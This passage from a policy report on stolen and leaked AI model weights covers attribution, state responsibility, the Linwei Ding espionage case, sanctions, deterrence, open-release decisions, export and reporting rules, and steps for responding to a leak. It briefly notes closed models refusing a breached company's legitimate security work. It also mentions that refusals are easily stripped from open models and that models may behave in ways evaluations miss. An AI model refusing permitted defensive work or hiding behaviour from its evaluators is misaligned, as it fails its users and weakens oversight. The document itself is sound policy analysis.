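Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic about attribution, partly because they think attackers "reliably make mistakes". But they drew nearly all their examples from published reports, and security companies mostly publish the cases they have solved. An attacker who made no mistakes would be unlikely to appear among their examples.

Later researchers have paid more attention to deception. In 2016 Brian Bartholomew and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then at Kaspersky, described attackers who had planted misleading timestamps, foreign words and other groups' malware. A more elaborate deception followed in February 2018, when malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the program matched a North Korean group's work so exactly that it seemed to prove the group was responsible, but Kaspersky showed that somebody had copied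 that part from the group's older malware and that it did not fit the rest of the program. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Florian Egloff, a political scientist, argued in 2020 that public attributions also give a skewed picture of who attacks whom, because governments and companies choose which cases to reveal for political, commercial and legal reasons. He wanted universities to be able to check such claims independently. Rid and Buchanan had also called for more openness, arguing that other experts can improve an attribution once they see the details. But the best evidence about a sponsor often comes from a spy or an intercepted call, which governments rarely reveal, and neither proposal solves that problem.

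### When a state is legally responsible

Under international law, a state is not responsible for everything that people on its territory do. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which international courts often apply even though they are not a treaty.

| Who stole or leaked the model | When the act counts as the state's |
|---|---|
| A soldier, intelligence officer or other official | When acting in an official capacity, even against orders |
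| A company or person with legal powers of government | When using those powers |
| A criminal group, company or individual | When acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
| Anyone else | If the state later adopts the act as its own |

Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a private group before the group's acts count as the state's. The United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not treat the contras' own violations as American acts, because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, under which overall control of an organised armed group was enough. The International Court of Justice rejected that test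 for state responsibility in 2007.

Suppose a government pays a criminal group and gives it hacking tools, and the group decides on its own to steal a model. Under the stricter test, the theft is probably not an act of the state. The government is still responsible for helping the group if that help broke a rule. Merely knowing about a theft involves even less control than supporting the thieves. US agencies claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, but awareness alone would not make those campaigns acts of the Chinese state.

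A state may have a separate duty not to let people use its territory to harm others. The International Court of Justice recognised such a duty in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, but governments disagree about whether and how it binds them online.

For a state to be responsible, the act must also have broken an international obligation, and international law has no general ban on spying. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage, but this was a political commitment. So even if an investigator proved that a foreign intelligence service stole a company's weights, lawyers could still disagree about whether the theft broke international law. The officers who carried it out would almost certainly have broken the victim country's criminal law.

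### Economic espionage and ordinary theft in US law

US criminal law has two offences for stealing trade secrets, which differ mainly in whom the thief expected to benefit. For ordinary theft, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. For economic espionage, they must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or something it controls. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

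Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports a ruling by Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, that economic espionage does not require the foreign government's involvement. He also ruled that the benefit to that government could be strategic or reputational rather than economic. A thief could thus be guilty of economic espionage even if no foreign official had heard of the theft, in which case China, for example, would not be responsible for it under international law. Conversely, a state could be responsible for a theft even though the thief is not guilty of economic espionage, if its intelligence service tricked the thief into believing they were working for a private company.

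### The Linwei Ding case

Chhabria made that ruling in the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a networking component. Ding took no model weights, but the designs would be most useful to someone who wanted to build a data centre for training large models.

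The dates of what he did turned out to be decisive.

| Date | Event, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding copies confidential files to his personal cloud account |
| June 2022 | The head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, writes to him about becoming its chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He visits China and meets investors |
| 2023 | He founds his own company in China, Zhisuan |
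| November 2023 | He circulates a document saying Zhisuan can copy and improve on Google's computing platform |
| Late 2023 | He applies to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer and leaves Google |

Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. In January 2026 the jury still convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

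On 20 August Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files between May 2022 and April 2023, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to the talent programme months later. Chhabria had already questioned whether the copying could support an espionage charge, at a hearing in May and again at a later one, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

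Chhabria had also warned before the trial that helping China as a country, or using an opportunity its government offered, was not the same as intending to help that government. Many governments want a strong domestic AI industry, so if a general benefit to that industry were enough, almost any engineer who took AI secrets to a start-up in such a country could be guilty of espionage.

In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude from the ruling that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof of intent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". But on 1 September Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen, and sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

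The evidence was stronger in another engineer's case. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage with turbine designs from his employer, General Electric. According to the summary in the Federal Reporter, a series of published court decisions, Zheng had sought money from local governments in China, told them how his businesses fitted national policy, and sent the secrets to his partner there. Ding's plans also had some connection to public bodies, but prosecutors could not tie those plans closely enough to the period when he copied the files.

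The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling in the Ding case, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An appeals court could restore the jury's espionage verdict without a new trial. So far, the courts have established that Ding stole the files but not that he did it to help a government.

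### Sanctions and private middlemen

Governments can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. It did not have to prove to a jury that anyone meant to help the Chinese government. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

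King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department had first used the same law in February, against the Russian company Operation Zero and two associates. Operation Zero is a broker of hacking tools and has advertised that its customers include the Russian government. The case appears to involve Peter Williams, a former executive at a US defence contractor, who pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling his employer's tools to a Russian broker. In such a case, an insider steals the tools, a private company buys them, and a state may end up with them without having ordered the theft. A broker could trade in model weights in the same way.

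Even a clear link to a state may not lead to a conviction. US prosecutors spent 15 years on an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and dropped it in July 2026. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that they did so "with prejudice", which means they can't bring the same charges again.

### A worked example with three suspects

Investigators often have a clue that fits several suspects. Suppose a company's weights have leaked, and the investigators start by giving an insider a probability of 0.5, a criminal group 0.3 and a state 0.2. They then discover that the thief used a tool previously seen only in one state's operations. They estimate the chance of finding that tool at 0.1 if the thief was an insider, 0.3 if it was a criminal group and 0.6 if it was a state. For each suspect:

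new probability = starting probability × chance of the clue ÷ sum of these products for all suspects

The products are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.12, which add up to 0.26. Dividing each by 0.26 gives the new probabilities.

| Suspect | Starting probability | After the clue | After the clue, if criminals may have planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Criminal group | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
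| State | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The state goes from the least likely suspect to the most likely. In the last column, the investigators have learned that criminals can buy the tool and might use it to frame the state, so they raise the chance that the criminals would leave the clue from 0.3 to 0.5. The criminals then overtake the state, as they would at any value above 0.4. That is a small change from 0.3, which was itself a guess.

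More clues don't always help. Suppose the thief also worked during the state's office hours, and the investigators use the original chances for this clue as well. If the two clues are independent, the probability that the state was behind the leak rises from 0.46 to 0.69. But someone who plants one false clue will probably plant a second that agrees with it, so the office hours may add almost no evidence.

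The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the three suspects is responsible. But an insider may be working for a state, in which case two of them are. The culprit may also be someone not on the list, such as a rival company or another developer's AI agents, as at Hugging Face in July 2026. If investigators leave out the real culprit, the formula still divides all the probability among the innocent suspects.

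Rid and Buchanan oppose this sort of arithmetic, arguing that nobody can calculate an attribution and that formulas can give a false impression of precision. The numbers above are invented, and an agency that published "46 percent" would be claiming to know more than it did. The exercise is still useful inside an investigation, because investigators have to say how likely each clue would be if they were wrong, and can see which guess the conclusion depends on.

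Rid and Buchanan recommend communicating the result with words such as "likely". On the standard scale used by US intelligence agencies, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and a 46 percent chance counts as "roughly even". The agencies state their confidence separately, to indicate how good their sources are. In this example, the investigators could honestly name the state as the leading suspect, but it would still be more likely than not that somebody else did it.

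### Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers

Nobody has publicly traced a leaked frontier model to a state, so the closest comparisons are two leaks of US government hacking tools, which were also files that anyone could copy and use.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents and code from the CIA's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. Investigators suspected Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had left the agency after quarrels with colleagues and managers, and searched his home within days. The published material matched a backup from early March 2016, which someone had opened on the evening of 20 April, according to system records. Other records showed that Schulte had restored his administrator access that evening and later deleted log files. A first jury could not agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison,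 a term that also covered possession of sexual images of children.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers appeared in August 2016 with hacking tools from the NSA. It first tried to auction them and later published many for free, with messages in strangely broken English. Investigators found two people who had taken large amounts of secret NSA material home. Both went to prison for that, but prosecutors charged neither with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Many experts suspect Russian intelligence, mainly because of the timing and because the group made little effort to earn money. No government has published evidence for this, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

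| | Vault 7 | Shadow Brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tools | CIA | NSA |
| Who published them | WikiLeaks | An unknown group |
| Link to one copy | A dated backup on an internal system | None made public |
| Link to a person | Administrator records from one evening | None made public |
| Result | An insider convicted after two trials | No public answer |

The Vault 7 investigators could start with a date and a small group of people who had access to one system. Even so, they were fortunate that the thief gave the files to WikiLeaks. The CIA acknowledged in an internal report that if a foreign state had received the files and kept them secret, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

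Who uses leaked files is also poor evidence of who leaked them. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm used one of the published NSA tools to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the worm, but North Korea could have downloaded the tool after it was published. Even use before a leak can mislead. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had used versions of some NSA tools months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. The closest equivalent for a model is distillation, in which a group trains its own model on another model's outputs without needing its weights.

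### Would the risk of being caught deter a state?

A state might give a powerful model to a terrorist or criminal group and hope that nobody would trace it back. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press addressed a similar fear in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013). They argued that a state would expect the victim of an attack to identify it as the source and retaliate, so it would be as reluctant to pass on a weapon as to use one itself.

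Lieber and Press divided the tracing into two stages, in which the victim first identifies the group and then the state that supplied it. In a decade of data, they found that investigators had identified the attackers in 97 percent of terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. They thought identifying the state would be easy because few states sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

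The first stage would probably work about as well for a mass killing planned with a model's help. Rid and Buchanan observe that governments put more effort into attribution when the damage is greater. But the argument is much weaker at the second stage.

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suppliers | A handful of states | States, developers, hosting companies, customers, thieves |
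| At the source | Material goes missing | The original stays where it was |
| Afterwards | The group uses up what it has | The group can make and pass on any number of copies |
| The attack | Obviously nuclear | Victims may not know that anyone used a model |
| Forensic evidence | The material's composition may point to a plant | Weights can identify the model and perhaps the copy, if investigators find them |

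Open-weight models make denial easier still. They have recently trailed closed models by about four months, so a state accused of supplying a model to a group could often say that the group had downloaded one just as good. The state could also claim that hackers had stolen its copy, and the leaks from the CIA and the NSA would make that believable. A mark in the weights would help show which copy the group had, but not whether the state had handed it over. The state would also be unlikely to mark a copy it meant to deny supplying.

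Attribution deters only if punishment is likely to follow:

chance of punishment = chance of attribution × chance that the victim retaliates once it knows

A supplier's risk of punishment is the chance that the victim traces the leak multiplied by the chance that the victim then responds seriously. If both are 90 percent, as they might be after a nuclear attack, the risk is 81 percent. If a victim has a 40 percent chance of tracing a model and a 25 percent chance of responding seriously, the risk is 10 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but the record of state hacking suggests that the chance of a serious response is often low. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, and less than three years later blamed it for WannaCry. Rid and Buchanan warned that states might stop fearing exposure if it had no real consequences.

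Exposure alone has some effect. After the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. The hackers eventually resumed, so this is evidence of disruption more than deterrence. A group that already had a model's weights could keep using them without a pause after its supplier was exposed.

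A state has other reasons not to give its best models to a group it supports. The group might use the model against the state, sell it to an enemy or lose it to a thief, and the state could not get it back. The state might therefore prefer to run the model on its own servers and give the group access, which it could end at any time. This arrangement would leave payments, accounts and network traffic for an intelligence agency to find. If the state also directed how the group used the model, it would come closer to the level of control that makes a state legally responsible for a group's acts.

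## Deciding on open release, and responding when weights are already out

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so before release it has to find out what the model can do. Developers have no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous for open release while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. They propose tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model further only when it has credible evidence that it can control the risks.

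### Four release options

| Option | How it works | Test results that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can download the weights from the first day | Even after harmful retraining, the model is no better at dangerous tasks than models people can already download |
| Staged release | The developer offers hosted access or a smaller version first, and the weights weeks or months later | The model is somewhat more dangerous than existing ones, but defenders could prepare for it in that time |
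| Access for vetted users | Approved organisations use the model on the developer's servers or receive copies | The model is much better at attacks, but also very useful to people who repair software |
| No outside access | Only the developer's staff use the model | The model gives non-experts serious help with a weapon that could kill many people, and safeguards don't reliably stop it |

To justify a full release, the developer has to test the most dangerous version that others could make from its weights, as OpenAI tried to do before it published gpt-oss. The developer should compare that version with existing models, because only the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, counts against releasing. Özcan and colleagues also cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, so the developer should test the effects of well-intentioned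 retraining too.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Such a delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Z.ai's two-week delay let a few security partners study GLM-5.3, but most organisations need longer than that to fix their systems.

Vetted access can mean giving approved users a copy of the weights or letting them use a model hosted on the developer's servers. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers and lost control of the weights in about a week. Anthropic kept Mythos on its own servers, and although outsiders got in, it could shut them out once it knew how they had done it. For a dangerous model, hosted access is much safer. If a vetted user needs a private copy, the developer can at least mark it so that a leak can be traced.

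A developer that is unsure can ask whether waiting for more tests is worth the cost:

gain from waiting = chance that the tests reveal a serious danger × harm avoided by not releasing − benefits lost during the delay

Suppose a three-month delay for testing would cost users $60 million in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous model would cause $2 billion in additional harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that testing will show the model is dangerous is above 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and real estimates of the harm could differ by a factor of a hundred. If an equally capable model is already public, waiting prevents almost no harm, so the developer may as well release. The calculation assumes that the developer would actually cancel the release after a bad result.

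### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. More than 200 organisations eventually signed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

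The letter's economic argument is that open weights let organisations build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition between developers and hosts lowers prices. American companies evidently find this persuasive. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and that the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

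The security argument for open release is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to look for weaknesses and simulate attacks. Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that only its developer can detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one developer affects many users.

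*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and hosts such as Fireworks AI charge customers for access. This financial interest is a reason to check the signatories' claims, but it doesn't make them false.

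### The case for limits on dangerous models

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He objects to releasing dangerous models without testing them first. He argues that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed models because safeguards are hard to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and the developer can't withdraw them.

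He also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he says, it could help attackers much more, because a sufficiently capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He also supports controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation, mainly because his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States. He fears this whether or not that government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army.

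Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning he wants rules only Anthropic can easily satisfy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that objecting to powerful AI only when the wrong state has it may be sound US policy but is not a safety argument. Neither criticism addresses the point about recall, which applies equally to weights from an American start-up.

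### Testing the disputed claims

Amodei and the letter both oppose a general ban on open weights and support narrow legal measures against abusive distillation. They also agree that open models widen access and give customers more control. Both support testing, but the letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is close to Amodei's position if a test result counts as a demonstration. But if people must be harmed first, the protections will come too late for any model whose weights are already public.

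They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. When Hugging Face was broken into in July, it used GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help, which supports the letter. The Indian Express adds that other security researchers had already complained about such refusals. But vetted access to a closed model with fewer restrictions might have met the same need. And when Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 some public Firefox fixes, it built working attacks from them. A company with its own security staff can use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, but a small hospital with old software probably can't. The evidence shows that some defenders need open models, but not that publishing a more dangerous one helps defenders overall.

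The claim that openness leads to better safeguards is partly right. Researchers needed open weights to discover why refusals are so easy to remove and to test methods such as TAR. But their findings also help people who want to remove refusals, and the improvements don't reach copies already in use. The comparison with open-source software is misleading because the owner of a web server wants to install fixes for its flaws, while somebody misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

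The letter is right that closed models aren't inherently safe, as the unauthorised use of Mythos showed, but their developers can repair a weakness once they find it.

Amodei's argument is much more convincing about the damage a biological attack could do than about whether a model would make one easy. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating much of the world took far longer. A prepared attacker could do enormous damage in that time. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most, but it can't rule out serious help from later models, and Amodei himself says testing should settle the question.

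He is probably also right that banning American businesses from using open models would do little against misuse, since criminals would ignore the ban. But a restriction could still be useful for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that these models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

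### US export rules for weights

In January 2025 the US government created its first export control specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the most advanced closed weights to any other country, with exceptions for many companies from allied countries. It also set security conditions for storing weights in riskier places. Open weights and the use of closed models through an API were exempt.

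According to King & Spalding, the control applied only to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's larger V4 model used about a tenth of that in its first, longest stage of training. A rule with this threshold could therefore miss a very capable model that was trained efficiently.

The control never had practical effect. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind the rule, as Pillsbury reports. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removed the export category for model weights and most of the rest of the 2025 framework. General restrictions, such as those on dealing with sanctioned parties, still apply.

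A licence requirement would not have deterred a thief, though the storage conditions might have made copies abroad harder to steal. The November rule instead targets the use of advanced chips in foreign data centres by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule's threshold "notably low", but it equals about 760 NVIDIA H100s, and running one copy of a leaked model with a trillion weights would take only eight.

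### Reporting duties and the EU code

A developer may not have to report the theft of its weights to any authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, treats unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to require death or injury too. Legislators originally passed a version that covered any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, but then amended it to follow California's law closely.

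| Rules | Status in December 2026 | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | When the theft results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Apparently on the same condition | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties in the AI Act | When the theft is a serious security breach | 5 days |

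Both states' laws use the same 10²⁶ threshold as the old export rule, so they may also miss efficiently trained models. California does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the code of practice, which explains how to comply, must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and outside non-state groups. The code waives its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Özcan and colleagues note that the code asks developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

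The US Congress may eventually set a national minimum. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a November draft of the FRONTIER Act that would do so and would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

### US action on Chinese open-weight models

In December 2026 American companies could still legally download and use Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government had not put the developers on its main list of restricted foreign companies over distillation. According to Yeni Şafak, a Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies. In their November report, the two House committees recommended extending this ban to other Chinese models, to federal contract work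 and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

Two bills would put restrictions into law. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using the models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, or their derivatives. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders had agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defence bill, but negotiators had not yet published the text. Section 1651 might therefore still change or be dropped.

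The definition of a derivative would be hard to enforce. According to Zhou Zhou, it covers models made from a restricted one by further training, compression, merging or distillation. Inspectors could often detect the first three by comparing weights, but to detect distillation they would have to rely on the vendor's records or on marks in the original model's answers.

### The order of response

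Once private copies of a leaked model exist, nobody can make it secret again. The response can still prevent a second theft, help identify the source and reduce the harm.

| Step | What it can still achieve | Who must act if the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Show how the files got out, and perhaps who took them | Hosts and cloud providers, at the request of police |
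| 2. Confirm what escaped | Separate real leaks from false claims | Government testers or independent researchers |
| 3. Notify authorities | Start investigations and requests for foreign evidence | Hosts, customers and the developer's own government |
| 4. Revoke exposed credentials | End the intruder's access, but not the use of stolen files | Whoever issued the credentials |
| 5. Ask hosts to remove copies | Reduce casual downloads | Hosts, under their own rules or a court order |
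| 6. Warn those at risk | Help likely victims prepare | National cybersecurity and health agencies |
| 7. Use the time available | Repair weaknesses before others exploit them | Software makers, suppliers and other defenders in each country |

If a thief is still copying the weights, cutting the connection comes first. At 100 megabits per second, the thief would have only about a third of a model the size of Kimi K3 after 12 hours, and those files would probably be useless without the rest.

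### Finding out what happened

Investigators should copy access logs and the memory of affected machines before anyone restarts or cleans the machines. They should also save the leaked files, their hashes and any messages from the seller, and record who handles this evidence. Many services automatically delete old logs, which may disappear within weeks. US authorities can order a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and renew the order once, while they seek a warrant. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can also ask each other to preserve data quickly. China has not joined, so if a Chinese developer and its government refuse to help, foreign investigators may have only what hosts and downloaders can give them.

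Investigators next need to establish whether the leak contains weights, code or only access to a hosted model, and whether the files are complete. The developer can compare the weights with its own. If it won't help, investigators can compare them with published models, but they may be unable to prove that the weights came from an unpublished one. They should open the files on an isolated machine, because criminals have used a supposed leak to spread malware. They also need to measure what the model can do with its refusals removed. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities within weeks of its release, so a government can get at least a preliminary answer quickly. If the model is no more capable than one anyone can download, the last two steps become much less urgent.

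The developer should tell the authorities without waiting for a legal deadline. Police can request evidence from abroad and may recognise the intruder from another case, and a cybersecurity agency can check whether the same group has broken into other companies. A foreign developer may have no duty to report to the country where people are using the leaked model. The EU has more influence over foreign developers than most jurisdictions, because its AI Act applies to those that offer their models there. Elsewhere, the first notice may have to come from a hosting service or a researcher who finds the files.

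### Limiting further spread

Revoking credentials still matters after weights are stolen, because an intruder with a working password can return for the next version. The developer should replace all exposed passwords and keys at the same time, including any in leaked code, because an intruder who loses one may quickly switch to another. If the keys belong to a foreign service, its customers can usually cancel their own.

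Removal requests mainly stop people who have not yet downloaded the model. If 1,000 people a day download a leaked model, removing it after two days instead of 20 prevents 18,000 downloads but leaves 2,000 copies, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. Anthropic's takedown notices for the Claude Code source had the same limit. BitTorrent has no central host to ask for removal, though search engines and sites that list the links may cooperate. A request also publicly confirms that the files are genuine.

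The legal basis for removing weights is uncertain. An automated process produces them, so it is unclear whether US copyright law protects them. Even if it does, only the owner or its agent can send a valid takedown notice. A foreign developer can send one itself or through a lawyer, but if it doesn't, a government would need a court order or the host's voluntary help. The government can also ask commercial hosts to stop running the model, which would force users to find their own machines.

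### Warning likely victims and using the time

A useful warning states what the model can do and who should act. If the model can find software flaws, the makers of widely used programs need to know first, followed by organisations that are slow to install updates, such as hospitals. If it can help with biological weapons, the most important recipients are health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. The first warnings should usually be private, since a public warning also alerts criminals that the model is worth looking for. When the developer is abroad and silent, national agencies can base their warnings on their own tests.

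Defenders often have several months before an open-weight model matches a new closed one. A theft can reduce that to however long the thieves need to set up a server. For a software flaw, the period of danger is roughly:

days of exposure = days until users install the repair − days until attackers can exploit the flaw

If a company needs 30 days to repair a flaw and get its customers to install the update, and attackers need ten days to exploit it, the customers are exposed for 20 days. An early warning that lets the company start 14 days sooner cuts that to six days. Defenders can shorten the exposure further by using the best model they have to search their own software and disconnecting old systems they can't repair.

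Preparing for a biological attack takes much longer. Suppliers can begin stricter checks of orders for dangerous DNA sequences within days, but developing and stockpiling vaccines may take years. For a model with that sort of ability, most of the protection has to come from not releasing it and preventing its theft.
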